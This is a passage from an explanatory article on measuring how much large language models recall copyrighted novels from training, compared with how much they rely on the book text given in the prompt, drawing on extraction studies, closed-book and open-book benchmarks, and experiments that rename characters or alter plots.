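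The coverage figures are lower limits, partly because models reproduce more of a book when given a longer prompt. When the prompt contained 800 tokens of the original instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. A showcase may put an entire novel in the prompt, so a test with a short prompt could considerably understate what the model can recall in that setting.

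A memorized passage doesn't prove that the model trained on the whole book. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear in many places online.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later replaced the 0.1% threshold with one tailored to each book. For *The Hunger Games*, they set it using Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's cutoff. They removed the new book's quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest probability among the remaining passages as the threshold. Any passage of the old book above that threshold counts as memorized. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but only one passage of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

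Most of this stored text would never appear in practice. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the strictest of the thresholds, a model making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing it. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, a model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. It is unclear whether text stored this weakly could help a model summarize the book.

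### Books recovered from commercial models

Outsiders usually can't see these probabilities for commercial models, so researchers have to study the models' output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books. It counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book, so chance matches are very unlikely.

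Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. The longest near-exact passage was 9,070 words, from Gemini's version of *Harry Potter*.

Most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, though. The researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well, so a random selection would presumably have given lower figures. All four models failed to continue even the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, or of a novel from July 2025 that was too new for any of them to have trained on.

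The results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have stored much more than it produced. All four models are also more than a year old. Newer models could have stored more, since Cooper and colleagues found that later Llama models had stored more than earlier ones of similar size. They could also have stored less if developers have removed duplicate texts from the training data.

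### A disputed figure of 85 to 90 percent

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports high figures for many more books. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

That figure is an unreliable measure of memorization. The researchers had each model write 100 versions of every excerpt and counted a word of the book as reproduced if any version contained it in a matching run of at least five words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that five words are far too few, since researchers normally require about 37. A run such as "two cups on the table" could turn up in any novel. The prompts also contained detailed summaries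 of the excerpts, so a model could sometimes match the book by rearranging words from the summary. Cooper is the lead author of the two studies of open-weight models and has a rival method, but the objections are sound.

High coverage doesn't always mean that a model reproduced long passages. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no version matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. In Liu and colleagues' larger experiment, average coverage was 48.5%, but more than three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average book.

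Liu and colleagues compared the models' output with unrelated books and found much lower scores, so general English phrases don't account for all of the coverage. But that comparison can't rule out help from the summaries. Cooper points out that this would require running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training cutoffs, which Liu and colleagues didn't do.

Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine, and the longest ran to more than 460 words. Liu and colleagues found that matching runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* with GPT-4o. Both books are popular, and across all 81 books, coverage rose with the number of Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70). The three models' scores for individual books were also closely correlated (at least 0.90). Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, which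 is plausible, but the models also received the same summaries, and books in plain, predictable prose would tend to score higher with all three models even if none had memorized them.

### What stored wording implies about a summary

Several of the books that models have stored most fully are also often used in demonstrations. MosaicML and Anthropic both used *The Great Gatsby* in 2023, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered 97.5% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Harry Potter series, which ck_one used on Hacker News, includes the most thoroughly memorized novel in these studies. The studies tested different models from the ones in the demonstrations, and storage varies too much between models to apply the same percentages. Still, when a developer demonstrates a large model with a book this famous, readers can reasonably assume that the model has stored some of the text unless the developer shows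 otherwise.

Evidence that a model has stored a book's text doesn't establish that a particular summary drew on it. Most of the probes supply the words just before the stored passage, and a request for a summary doesn't do this unless the prompt includes the book. The summary itself is also weak evidence, because a competent retelling contains few long quotations whether the model read the book in the prompt or recalled it from training.

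GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* shows a model reproducing a book's content without its wording. Ahmed and colleagues found nothing in the output that they could count as recovered text. But given only the opening of the novel, the model wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar stands alone in the snow against the Others, who carry swords as thin as ice and kill him while Will looks on. The researchers searched the novel for phrases from this scene and confirmed that the model had not copied it. GPT-4.1 could evidently have summarized the prologue without the book. The researchers didn't measure how often models reproduced content in this way, but they noticed familiar plots and names in the output of all four models.

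## Tests that withhold the text

Probes for stored wording show that a model can recall parts of a book, but not how much that recall would help with a given task. The simplest way to find out is to run the task twice, once with the book in the prompt and once without, as ck_one eventually did with the Harry Potter spells. The closed-book score shows how well the model does from recall alone. Using the two scores to estimate how well the model reads requires a little arithmetic and some assumptions.

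### How the arithmetic works

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about a novel without the text and 70 with it. The text could help only with the 40 questions the model missed without it, and it helped with 10 of those, or a quarter. The 10-point gain therefore understates how useful the text was.

In general, if recall answers a share c of the questions and reading answers a share r of the rest, the open-book score o is

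o = c + (1 − c)r

which rearranges to

r = (o − c) / (1 − c)

In the example, r = (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

The formula assumes that a model given the text still gets right every question it could answer from memory. Treating r as the model's reading ability, meaning the share of all the questions it could answer by reading if it had never seen the book, also requires independence. The questions the model can recall must be neither easier nor harder to answer by reading than the others. This is doubtful, because the main events of a novel are the easiest to recall and are also easy to find in the text, where they come up repeatedly. The remaining questions are then harder than average, so r understates how well the model reads.

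Let R be the share of questions that the model could answer by reading alone, and b the share that it could answer both by reading and from memory. Then o = c + R − b. Without assuming independence, b can be anywhere from 0 to c, so R can be anywhere from o − c to o. In the example, that range is 10% to 70%, so the figure of 25% depends heavily on the independence assumption.

Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. A model that picks at random from four options when it doesn't know the answer will be right a quarter of the time, so a score of s means it knew (s − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. A closed-book score of 60% means the model knew about 47%. The correction doesn't change r, the estimate of what the text added, because it divides both o − c and 1 − c by 0.75. Random guessing therefore inflates estimates of what a model remembers without distorting r.

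The formula also treats 100% as the best possible score, although some questions are too hard for the model even when it is given the right page. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) replaces the 1 in the denominator with the model's score when the prompt contains only the passages needed for the answer. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved with the full text. If two models each gain 30 points from a long document, but would have gained 40 and 80 points from the relevant passages alone, the first achieved 75% of its possible improvement and the second 37.5%.

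According to Xia, this measure requires the same model, questions and scoring in every run, and the passages must improve on the closed-book score. The score with only the relevant passages isn't a true maximum, since the surrounding text sometimes contains useful extra information.

### The same questions with and without the novels

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used closed-book and open-book tests with 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, 65 of them in the public domain. Most of the question writers were university students of English, who chose novels they already knew. Many questions concern small details, such as how many candles Madame Magloire lights when the Bishop last dines with Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. The researchers designed question templates after testing GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for weaknesses in reading and remembering novels, so closed-book scores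 on ordinary questions about the same novels would probably have been higher.

Each model answered every question both by choosing from four options and by writing a short answer. The models are now outdated, but the study still illustrates the method well. The table adds r to the published scores.

| Model | Four options: without novel | With novel | r | Written answer: without novel | With novel | r |
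|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.94% | 71.80% | 28% | 34.30% | 46.88% | 19% |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.77% | 66.84% | 31% | 22.36% | 46.04% | 30% |
| InternLM2-Chat-20b | 33.05% | 49.18% | 24% | 15.51% | 32.37% | 20% |
| InternLM2-Chat-7b | 33.58% | 43.51% | 15% | 14.12% | 30.90% | 20% |

(The drops between conditions that Wang and colleagues print differ from these by up to three points, because they don't quite match the paper's own open-book scores.)

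GPT-4 could have got most of its open-book score from recall. After correction for guessing, its multiple-choice score was about 48% without the novels and 62% with them. Its closed-book score on written answers was lower, at 34%, partly because it is easier to recognize an answer than to produce one. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong options, and the researchers rewrote any that were too close to the right answer. If some of the wrong options were implausible, a model could rule them out and guess correctly more than 25% of the time.

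The values of r rank the models differently from the open-book scores. GPT-4 had higher open-book scores than Claude 2.1 in both formats, but Claude 2.1 had the higher r in both. On written answers, GPT-4 scored 16 points more than InternLM2-Chat-7b, the smallest model at 7 billion weights, but their values of r were nearly the same. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-4's whole advantage over the smaller model came from knowing the novels better.

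That conclusion is too strong because it depends heavily on the independence assumption. GPT-4 could recall more than twice as many of the written answers as InternLM2-Chat-7b, so the questions it couldn't answer from memory were probably more obscure. Without the assumption, GPT-4's reading ability could be anywhere from 13% to 47%, and the smaller model's anywhere from 17% to 31%. The scores don't show which model read better, although many people would take the open-book column as evidence that GPT-4 did.

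GPT-4 also received less text, because the novels and their questions averaged more than 200,000 tokens and its context window held only 128,000. The researchers cut the ends off the longer books to fit. This probably caused one of the errors they print. Asked who Percy Grimm is in William Faulkner's *Light in August*, GPT-4 answered that he does not appear in the novel. Grimm enters only near the end of a long book, so he may well have been missing from the text GPT-4 received, though Wang and colleagues class the error as overlooking a detail. If he was missing, GPT-4's answer was correct for the text in its prompt, and it wasn't relying on recall.

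Another of their examples suggests the opposite. GPT-4 labeled Miss Maria Ward and Lady Bertram in *Mansfield Park* as sisters, when they are the same woman before and after her marriage. The novel's first sentence makes this clear, and cutting off the end of the text would not have removed it. The error is a natural one for a model that has partly memorized the plot, which begins with three sisters who marry very differently.

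Some researchers have treated closed-book questions as tests of reading. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2024) present *LFED* as a test of how well models comprehend long fiction. It has 1,304 questions about 95 novels, but the researchers never gave the models any of the novels. ChatGPT scored 57% on the four-option questions, or about 43% after the correction for guessing. Yu and colleagues argue that the test reflects real understanding because their annotators wrote new questions that couldn't have been in the training data. New questions rule out memorized answers, but the score still measures content knowledge, because models can use what they already know about the novels to answer.

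A good closed-book result is also easy to overinterpret. *BookWorm* (2024), which introduces a dataset of character descriptions and analyses, includes a run in which the models received none of the story. It takes the results as a sign that the models had seen the test texts in training. They may have, but study guides and reviews could also explain the results. The study also found that models did better when the prompt included a summary of the story, which it attributes to the summaries and reference descriptions coming from the same websites.

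### Summaries from memory and from the full text

Summaries don't have an answer key, so there is no simple way to calculate r for them. In the closest direct test, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics. Each model wrote ten summaries of each book, five from only the title and author and five from the full text. The books ranged in length from *A Doll's House* (under 30,000 words) to *The Count of Monte Cristo* (close to half a million).

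Both models then served as judges. For each book, a judge compared every summary from memory with every summary from the full text, 25 pairs in all. It scored a pair 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the summary from the full text was, and 0 for a tie. A book's total can therefore range from −25, if the full-text summaries were always more complete, to 25, if the summaries from memory always were. The researchers did all of this at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses words.

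The average across the 25 books was negative for every combination of writer, judge and temperature, and many books scored below −20. The models had certainly trained on these books, but having the text still improved their summaries of most of them. This is good evidence that when a model summarizes a classic from its full text, it usually draws on more than what it already knew.

Memory won in some conditions for four books:

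- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did.
- *Ulysses* had positive scores in most conditions, though they changed a lot with the temperature.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

Fu and colleagues conclude that models sometimes do better by recalling a book than by reading it. They suggest that models struggle to follow the structure of an experimental novel like *Ulysses* and lose track of the middle of a very long one like *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either.

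At least one of the four results has a simpler possible explanation. The researchers looked at samples of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* and found that some were incomplete, although the model had not reached its output limit. They suspect that Gemini was working through the poem section by section and that there were too many sections. A summary that stops early will lose on completeness to almost any summary that reaches the end, however well the model read the part it covered. GPT-4.1 did better with the text than without it, so a model of that generation could handle the poem.

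The model judging the summaries was asked only which was more complete, so an invented scene could count in a summary's favor. The judge didn't have the book either, and could recognize an invention only from its own memory. This probably helped the summaries written from memory, since Coronado-Blázquez had found made-up events in summaries of that kind. The prompt also included an instruction to return 1 if the first summary "contains more information at the end", which a model might read literally as a question about the ending.

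In the published prompt, the summary from memory always comes first, and the researchers don't report swapping the order. Models used as judges can favor one position over the other. GPT-4.1 judged the summaries from memory more favorably than Gemini did, whichever model had written them, and a bias toward the first position is one possible reason. The researchers read some of the summaries of the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the judges, but they give no figures.

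The scores are also less precise than they look. The 25 comparisons for a book involve only ten summaries, so one incomplete summary affects five comparisons. The scale doesn't measure how much better one summary is than another, so a score of −25 could mean that the summaries from memory left out half the plot, or that they each left out one minor character.

The study's larger problem is that it compares memory alone with memory plus the text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading. The full-text prompt omitted the title and author, but a model will recognize *Hamlet* without them, and nobody can check whether it followed the instruction to ignore what it knew. This makes the four exceptions strange, because the model still had its memory and could in principle have written the same summary as before. Adding the text must have changed how it approached the task, for example by leading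 it to summarize section by section. That is a weakness, but it doesn't prove that the model understood the text poorly.

### Benchmarks that remove what models already know

Researchers can also run the closed-book test first and throw out every question that models answer correctly. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SagaScale* for 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. A model wrote questions from passages of each novel together with its page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese equivalent. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then tried to answer them without the book, and the researchers removed every question that any of the four got right.

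Du and colleagues started with 11,584 questions and kept 1,124. Some filters removed questions that had doubtful answers or that few people would ask. The closed-book filter removed questions that at least one of four models could answer without the novel's text. The researchers don't give a separate count for this filter, but they report that it removed most of the questions, which suggests that an unfiltered test would be highly exposed to memorization.

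On the remaining questions, closed-book scores ranged from 3.8% to 11.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% with the full novel in the prompt and 10.4% without it, which gives an r of 77%. GPT-4.1 scored 72.1% with the novel and 4.4% without it, for an r of 71%. After this kind of filtering, the open-book score is close to r, so the formula makes little difference.

The closed-book scores are low partly because the filter kept only questions that four of the tested models had just failed. More surprisingly, those four models still got between 4% and about 10% right when they tried again. A model's answers vary between attempts, and the grading may too, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has no memory of the fact.

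A filter like this also tends to keep faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Du and colleagues checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found 95 fully correct. One of the two sample questions they print asks how Toad gets away from the engine driver and gives the source as *Oliver Twist*, but the scene is from *The Wind in the Willows*. The error may be only in the figure, but if the benchmark has the same label, a model could fail the question because of the wrong title.

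The filter will also become outdated because it reflects what four models from 2025 could recall. The researchers have published the questions and answers, so newer models may have trained on them. It would be useful to run the same check with current models on older public benchmarks such as NarrativeQA and LongBench, whose questions have been online for years.

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used a more lenient rule. The researchers started with 1,604 questions about 24 long case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried every question without the file, and the researchers removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models got right, leaving 1,414. They report a closed-book score of 5.7% on the remaining questions, and describe it as artificially low because of how they chose the questions. With the whole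 file in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 22.4%.

Removing a question when any one model answers it correctly without the text also removes some questions that a model guessed correctly. Requiring correct answers from two models avoids most of these removals, but it keeps questions that only one model has memorized, which gives that model an advantage.

The results for *RECON* also show why Xia's adjustment matters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17.8% with the whole case file and just 38.4% with only the relevant excerpts, so most of the questions were too hard for them even without the rest of the file. If their closed-book score was about 5%, r is only 13%, which makes them look like very poor readers, but by Xia's measure they achieved nearly 40% of the possible improvement.

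### When a guess looks like memory

The case files in *RECON* are fictional. A program generated the facts and a language model wrote them up, so no model could have learned them in training. Moharir and colleagues call their closed-book run a contamination filter, but the models must have guessed the answers to the 190 questions it removed, or worked them out from the wording of the questions.

Random guessing doesn't easily explain a removal rate of 11.8%. About a quarter of the questions ask for one of six options. On those, at least two of three models picking independently at random would be right about 7% of the time. Most of the other formats, such as selecting several options or putting events in order, should be harder to guess, and the models could also decline to answer. The removal rate therefore suggests that some questions gave hints, or that the models made similar guesses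 based on what usually happens in such cases.

The same thing can happen with novels, where it is much harder to detect. A model that has never seen a particular detective story may still guess that the least likely suspect did it. *LFED* includes some questions about a person or event that isn't in the novel, and the right answer is to say so. A small model called BELLE-7B-0.2M scored 59% on these, ahead of ChatGPT's 54%, but this is weak evidence that it knew the novels. It did far worse than ChatGPT overall, and Yu and colleagues suspect that its training included many questions marked as unanswerable, which made it more inclined to choose that option.

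The correction for guessing doesn't solve this, because it assumes a guesser is equally likely to pick any option. A better approach is to test a model on questions of the same type about an invented book. Its score there is a reasonable estimate of how much of its closed-book score comes from guessing.

### When the text prompts recall

Guessing makes a closed-book test overstate what a model remembers. The test can also understate it, which is a bigger problem for showcases. A model may not recall something it learned in training when given only a question, but might when given a page of the novel. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, could reproduce far more of *Beloved* when Cooper and colleagues gave it a longer stretch of the original. If having the novel in the prompt helps a model recall answers as well as wording, the true value of c in the open-book run is higher than the closed-book score,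 and part of r is due to memory rather than reading.

A small amount of this would change the results. GPT-4's score on written answers to the *NovelQA* questions rose from 34.3% to 46.9% when it had the novels. If the text had helped it remember another 5% of the answers, r would fall from 19% to 12%, and if it had helped with another 12.6%, r would be zero.

Wang and colleagues cut long novels short, which allows a rough check of whether seeing part of a book helps a model recall the rest. For questions whose evidence comes after the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 often had the earlier part of the book in its prompt but not the passage it needed. If the earlier part had helped it recall much more, its scores on these questions should have been well above its closed-book scores. They were slightly lower, at 59.2% against 60.9% with four options and 32.0% against 34.3% for written answers. This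 is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the closed-book figures cover all the questions, and those about late chapters may be harder to answer from memory. Even if the opening of a novel does little to prompt recall of a scene near the end, the words just before that scene might prompt much more.

Researchers could test this more directly by leaving the novel in the prompt and deleting only the passages that contain the answer. If the model could answer a question with the edited copy but not from the question alone, it would be using prompted recall or inferring the answer from the surrounding story. Researchers would have to delete every mention of the answer, because a novel often repeats the same fact in several places.

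The filtered benchmarks have the same weakness. Du and colleagues conclude from the low closed-book scores that a model needs real comprehension to do well on their questions. But the filter removed only answers that models could recall from the question alone, and models have probably still trained on the novels. Xia's measure doesn't solve this problem either, because it compares scores under different conditions and, as Xia acknowledges, can't identify what produced a particular answer. By contrast, *XL²Bench* (2024) makes recall less useful by replacing key information in existing fiction, and *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) does so by using recently published novels.

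## Tests that alter the text

Unlike a closed-book test, changing a detail in the source text can show whether a model answers from the text or from memory, at least on that detail. Mr Collins, for example, is a clergyman in *Pride and Prejudice*. If a researcher makes him a lawyer in the copy in the prompt and asks the model what he does for a living, "clergyman" would come from memory and "lawyer" from the text.

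Different ways of altering a text test different things. The simplest is to insert an unrelated sentence. The training data doesn't contain that sentence, so the model has to find it in the prompt, but finding it takes very little understanding of the book.

Researchers can also replace the names of people and places to stop the model from recognizing the book. If the model recognizes it anyway, the new names do little to control for memorization, because everything the model memorized about the plot still applies.

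Changing an event makes the remembered plot wrong, so this kind of test is informative only if the model recognizes the book. Events are also the hardest thing to edit, because later events depend on earlier ones. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Collins owes his parish to Lady Catherine de Bourgh and lives in the parsonage beside her park. If an edit made him a lawyer by changing only one line about his profession, the rest of the book would still describe him as a clergyman.

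### A software engineer in *The Great Gatsby*

In 2023, Anthropic expanded Claude's context window from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. To demonstrate this, the company gave Claude Instant the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, about 72,000 tokens, with one line changed. In the new line, Mr Carraway was "a software engineer that works on machine learning tooling at Anthropic". The company asked the model to spot what was different, and it answered correctly in 22 seconds.

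No published copy of *Gatsby* contains the altered line, so the answer had to come from the supplied text. The test is therefore a better demonstration than MosaicML's epilogue to the same novel.

But the model could have found the line by remembering that Nick Carraway is supposed to sell bonds or, even if it had never seen the novel, by noticing that a book set in 1922 shouldn't mention machine learning. The result doesn't show which it did, and neither requires following the story. *One Thousand and One Pairs* similarly criticizes tests that hide an unrelated sentence in a long document, since a sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings is easier to find.

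A harder version would give Nick a job that was common in the 1920s, such as selling insurance, wherever the novel mentions his work. The answer to "What does Nick do for a living?" would then differ between the edited text and the memorized original. Anthropic's question about what was different would work badly with this edit. An insurance salesman would not be out of place in the novel, so only a model that already knew the original could identify the change, and the question would partly test recall.

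### Novels with new names

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) created *∞Bench*, also known as InfiniteBench, a collection of long-document tests. They assumed that models might have seen many of its novels in training, along with film adaptations and online discussions. Annotators therefore replaced the most prominent names in each novel, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. They made the same replacements in the questions, answers and reference summaries.

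On multiple-choice questions about these "fake novels", GPT-4 scored 67% and Kimi-Chat scored 72%. Both scores are for the altered novels only, so they don't show how much changing the names reduced the advantage of having seen the originals.

According to a footnote in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, GPT-4 Turbo recognized the original novels from excerpts in which the names had been changed, and it identified the changed names. This is not surprising, since names make up a small part of a novel's wording. If Gatsby were renamed Harrison throughout *The Great Gatsby*, the green light, the eyes on the billboard and nearly all of Fitzgerald's text would remain.

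The footnote gives no figures, and it shows only that GPT-4 Turbo could recognize the novels, not that it did so while answering questions about them. But a model that recognized a novel could recall the plot and insert the new names, which appear throughout the text. The summarization task is especially vulnerable to memorization because Zhang and colleagues took their reference summaries from the web, and models may have trained on them, as with BookSum.

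*Recursive Sparse Attention* (November 2026) still used these novels, testing a method for handling very long inputs on 229 questions about 58 of them. For a separate test on long books, the researchers checked directly for overlap with the training data. They excluded any book whose title or web address was listed in the data's records, or that shared a sampled 50-word passage with the data. This check is much more reliable than renaming the characters, but it requires access to the training data.

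Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, used renaming as a precaution. They collected Goodreads ratings for 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025 and compared them with models' ratings for 150 of the novels. The models' training data ended in 2023, so contamination wasn't yet a problem. For future models that may have trained on the books, Yang and Jin made an anonymized test set by replacing names and places in their summaries of the novels. They don't report scores both with and without the original names, so the effect of anonymization is unknown.

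### What renaming does to scores

Other researchers have measured the effect, with mixed results. *STAGE* (2026) tested four models on 151 film screenplays and on copies with the titles and identifying names replaced. Each model answered the same 5,010 questions about both versions, using up to eight retrieved passages per question. With the new names, GPT-5.5 scored 1.3 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.8 lower, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B each scored 0.6 higher. When given only the questions, all four scored lower with the new names, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

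This is decent evidence that the original names gave the models little help when they also had passages from the screenplay. It is weaker evidence that recall gave them little help, because they may have recognized the films even without the original names. One sample question asks how Clara Ford goes from trying to stabilize a family crisis to taking over the house and breaking with Vivian Weston. The film is *August: Osage County*, where the characters are Barbara and Violet Weston. The renaming kept the surname Weston, and the question describes much of the plot. *STAGE* acknowledges that distinctive content may still reveal the work.

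The same study found a small effect on role-playing, where a model answers as a character at a particular point in the film and shouldn't use anything the character doesn't yet know. All four models kept to this limit better with the new names, but by no more than 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The original names may have prompted the models to use what they remembered about the characters. The researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so the result is only suggestive.

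Renaming had a larger effect in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize hostility behind polite words in drama scenes. The researchers made two versions of 508 questions, each with a different set of new names, and removed questions that depended on the original names. Four models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, although a model the researchers had trained for the task did not. The original names may have helped models identify which characters were enemies, and so which compliments were likely to be hostile. The new versions kept the dialogue and plot, so the study measured sensitivity to names rather than to everything the models had learned about the dramas.

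Renaming characters can lower a model's score even if the model hadn't been recalling the story. In *CineSubBench* (2026), five models wrote about films from their subtitles, and all five scored lower when the researchers changed the central characters' names. The drop was statistically clear for only two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *CineSubBench* notes that a new name can also differ from the original in its gender and cultural cues, how common it is, and how the model splits it into tokens. Any of these differences could make a text harder to process, even for a model that had never seen the film.

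Swapping characters' names within a story is a sharper test, because it can make the remembered answer wrong. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) asked three OpenAI models to identify the culprit in classic detective stories, most of which they had probably seen in training. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity", the culprit is James Windibank. If another character takes his name, a model that answers from memory will accuse the wrong person.

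Accuracy fell noticeably when Gupta swapped all the characters' names. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of using names from Harry Potter or those of film stars. Its abstract reports that widely recognized names lowered accuracy, but its results section reports higher accuracy with these names than with swapped ones. Recall could explain the higher accuracy, since a Harry Potter name can't be confused with the remembered culprit's, but swapped names could also be more confusing to read. The share of wrong answers that named the original culprit would help distinguish these explanations, but accuracy alone doesn't show it.

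### Familiar facts without copied answers

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) counted how often models repeated the original answer after the text had been altered. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Rules kept each article consistent. If an original reported fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the replacement figures also had to add up. They made ten altered versions of each article and asked nine models the same twelve questions about the original and every altered version.

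On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, all nine models scored lower with the invented articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Very few of the errors were remembered answers. Only about 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 325 wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the answer for the original article, and the share ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% across the nine models. Familiar subject matter therefore seems to help a model reason about a text even when it isn't copying an answer from memory. If the same is true of novels, a drop in score after renaming would overstate how often the model had been reciting the plot.

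However, the low rate of remembered answers doesn't show that a text overrides what a model has memorized when the two conflict. With every name and date replaced, an article based on the Apollo program may not have triggered anything the model had memorized about it. Tighidet and colleagues also varied the share of details they replaced. Accuracy fell as the share rose to about half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Recognizable articles with false details were apparently harder than unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if memory interfered with reading, but mixing real and invented details could also have made the articles more confusing.

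### When the text contradicts what a model remembers

Estimates of how often models follow a text that contradicts their training vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in short passages and found that models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages supporting a false answer, and the models followed them 96% of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, although the models had probably improved as well.

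The amount of evidence also matters. When Chen and colleagues gave models 50 to 100 passages in 2022, fewer than 3.6% of the answers came from memory. A novel that describes Mr Collins as a lawyer throughout is more like this experiment, while a single altered line that the rest of the book contradicts is closer to Longpre's.

The effect of a passage that contradicts a model's training also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that such contradictions lowered accuracy on every kind of task that required knowledge, but not on tasks that mainly involved copying from the passage. On one kind of task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible, contradictory passages than with passages that agreed with its training. Answering a question about Nick Carraway's job is close to copying, but summarizing *Gatsby* requires judgments about which events matter and why. A model could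 therefore pass the first test and still rely on recall for the second.

Changes with further consequences are also harder for models. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could combine a changed premise with other facts learned in training. GPT-4o generally solved the simpler problems, but models often relied on what they had learned when they had to infer the consequences of the change. If Elizabeth Bennet accepts Darcy's first proposal, for example, a model has to infer that his later one makes no sense. An editor who rewrites the later chapters removes this step, so the difficulty of the same change can depend on how much of the book the editor revises.

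By contrast, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found almost no effect when models turned short lists of facts into prose. Texts based on false facts scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true ones. But the researchers chose local Czech and Slovak subjects that models were less likely to know about, so an altered version of a famous novel could conflict more strongly with what a model has memorized.

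The experiment closest to changing the plot of a famous book is now rather old. Zhang, Ouni and Eger (2023), in *Cross-lingual Cross-temporal Summarization*, altered stories and checked whether GPT-3.5's summaries reflected the changes. The model could summarize every work in their collection from its title, author and year, so it could draw on memory instead of the altered text. Its accuracy was 71% when they swapped characters or other entities, 67% when they omitted part of the plot, and 53% when they negated a plot point. Current models would very likely do better, but no one seems to have run a comparable experiment with a current model and a full-length novel.

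### A changed ending

In the Brothers Grimm's "The Frog King", for example, a princess throws a talking frog against her bedroom wall, and he turns into a prince. In most modern retellings, she kisses him instead. Suppose a researcher rewrites the Grimms' ending so that the frog hits the wall, stays a frog and hops back to his well, then gives a model the altered tale and asks, "What happens to the frog at the end?"

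| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| He goes back to the well, still a frog. | The supplied text |
| He hits the wall and turns into a prince. | Recall of the Grimms' version |
| The princess kisses him and he turns into a prince. | Recall of a retelling, since the supplied text has no kiss |
| He stays a frog here, but in the original he becomes a prince. | The supplied text, with recall of the original |
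| He and the princess live happily ever after. | Unclear: recall, or a guess based on other fairy tales |

A correct answer shows only that the model used the text where the researcher changed it. If the model answers that the frog goes back to the well, it has almost certainly used the altered passage. But it may still have relied on recall for the golden ball, the princess's promise and the dinner at the castle, which are the same in both versions.

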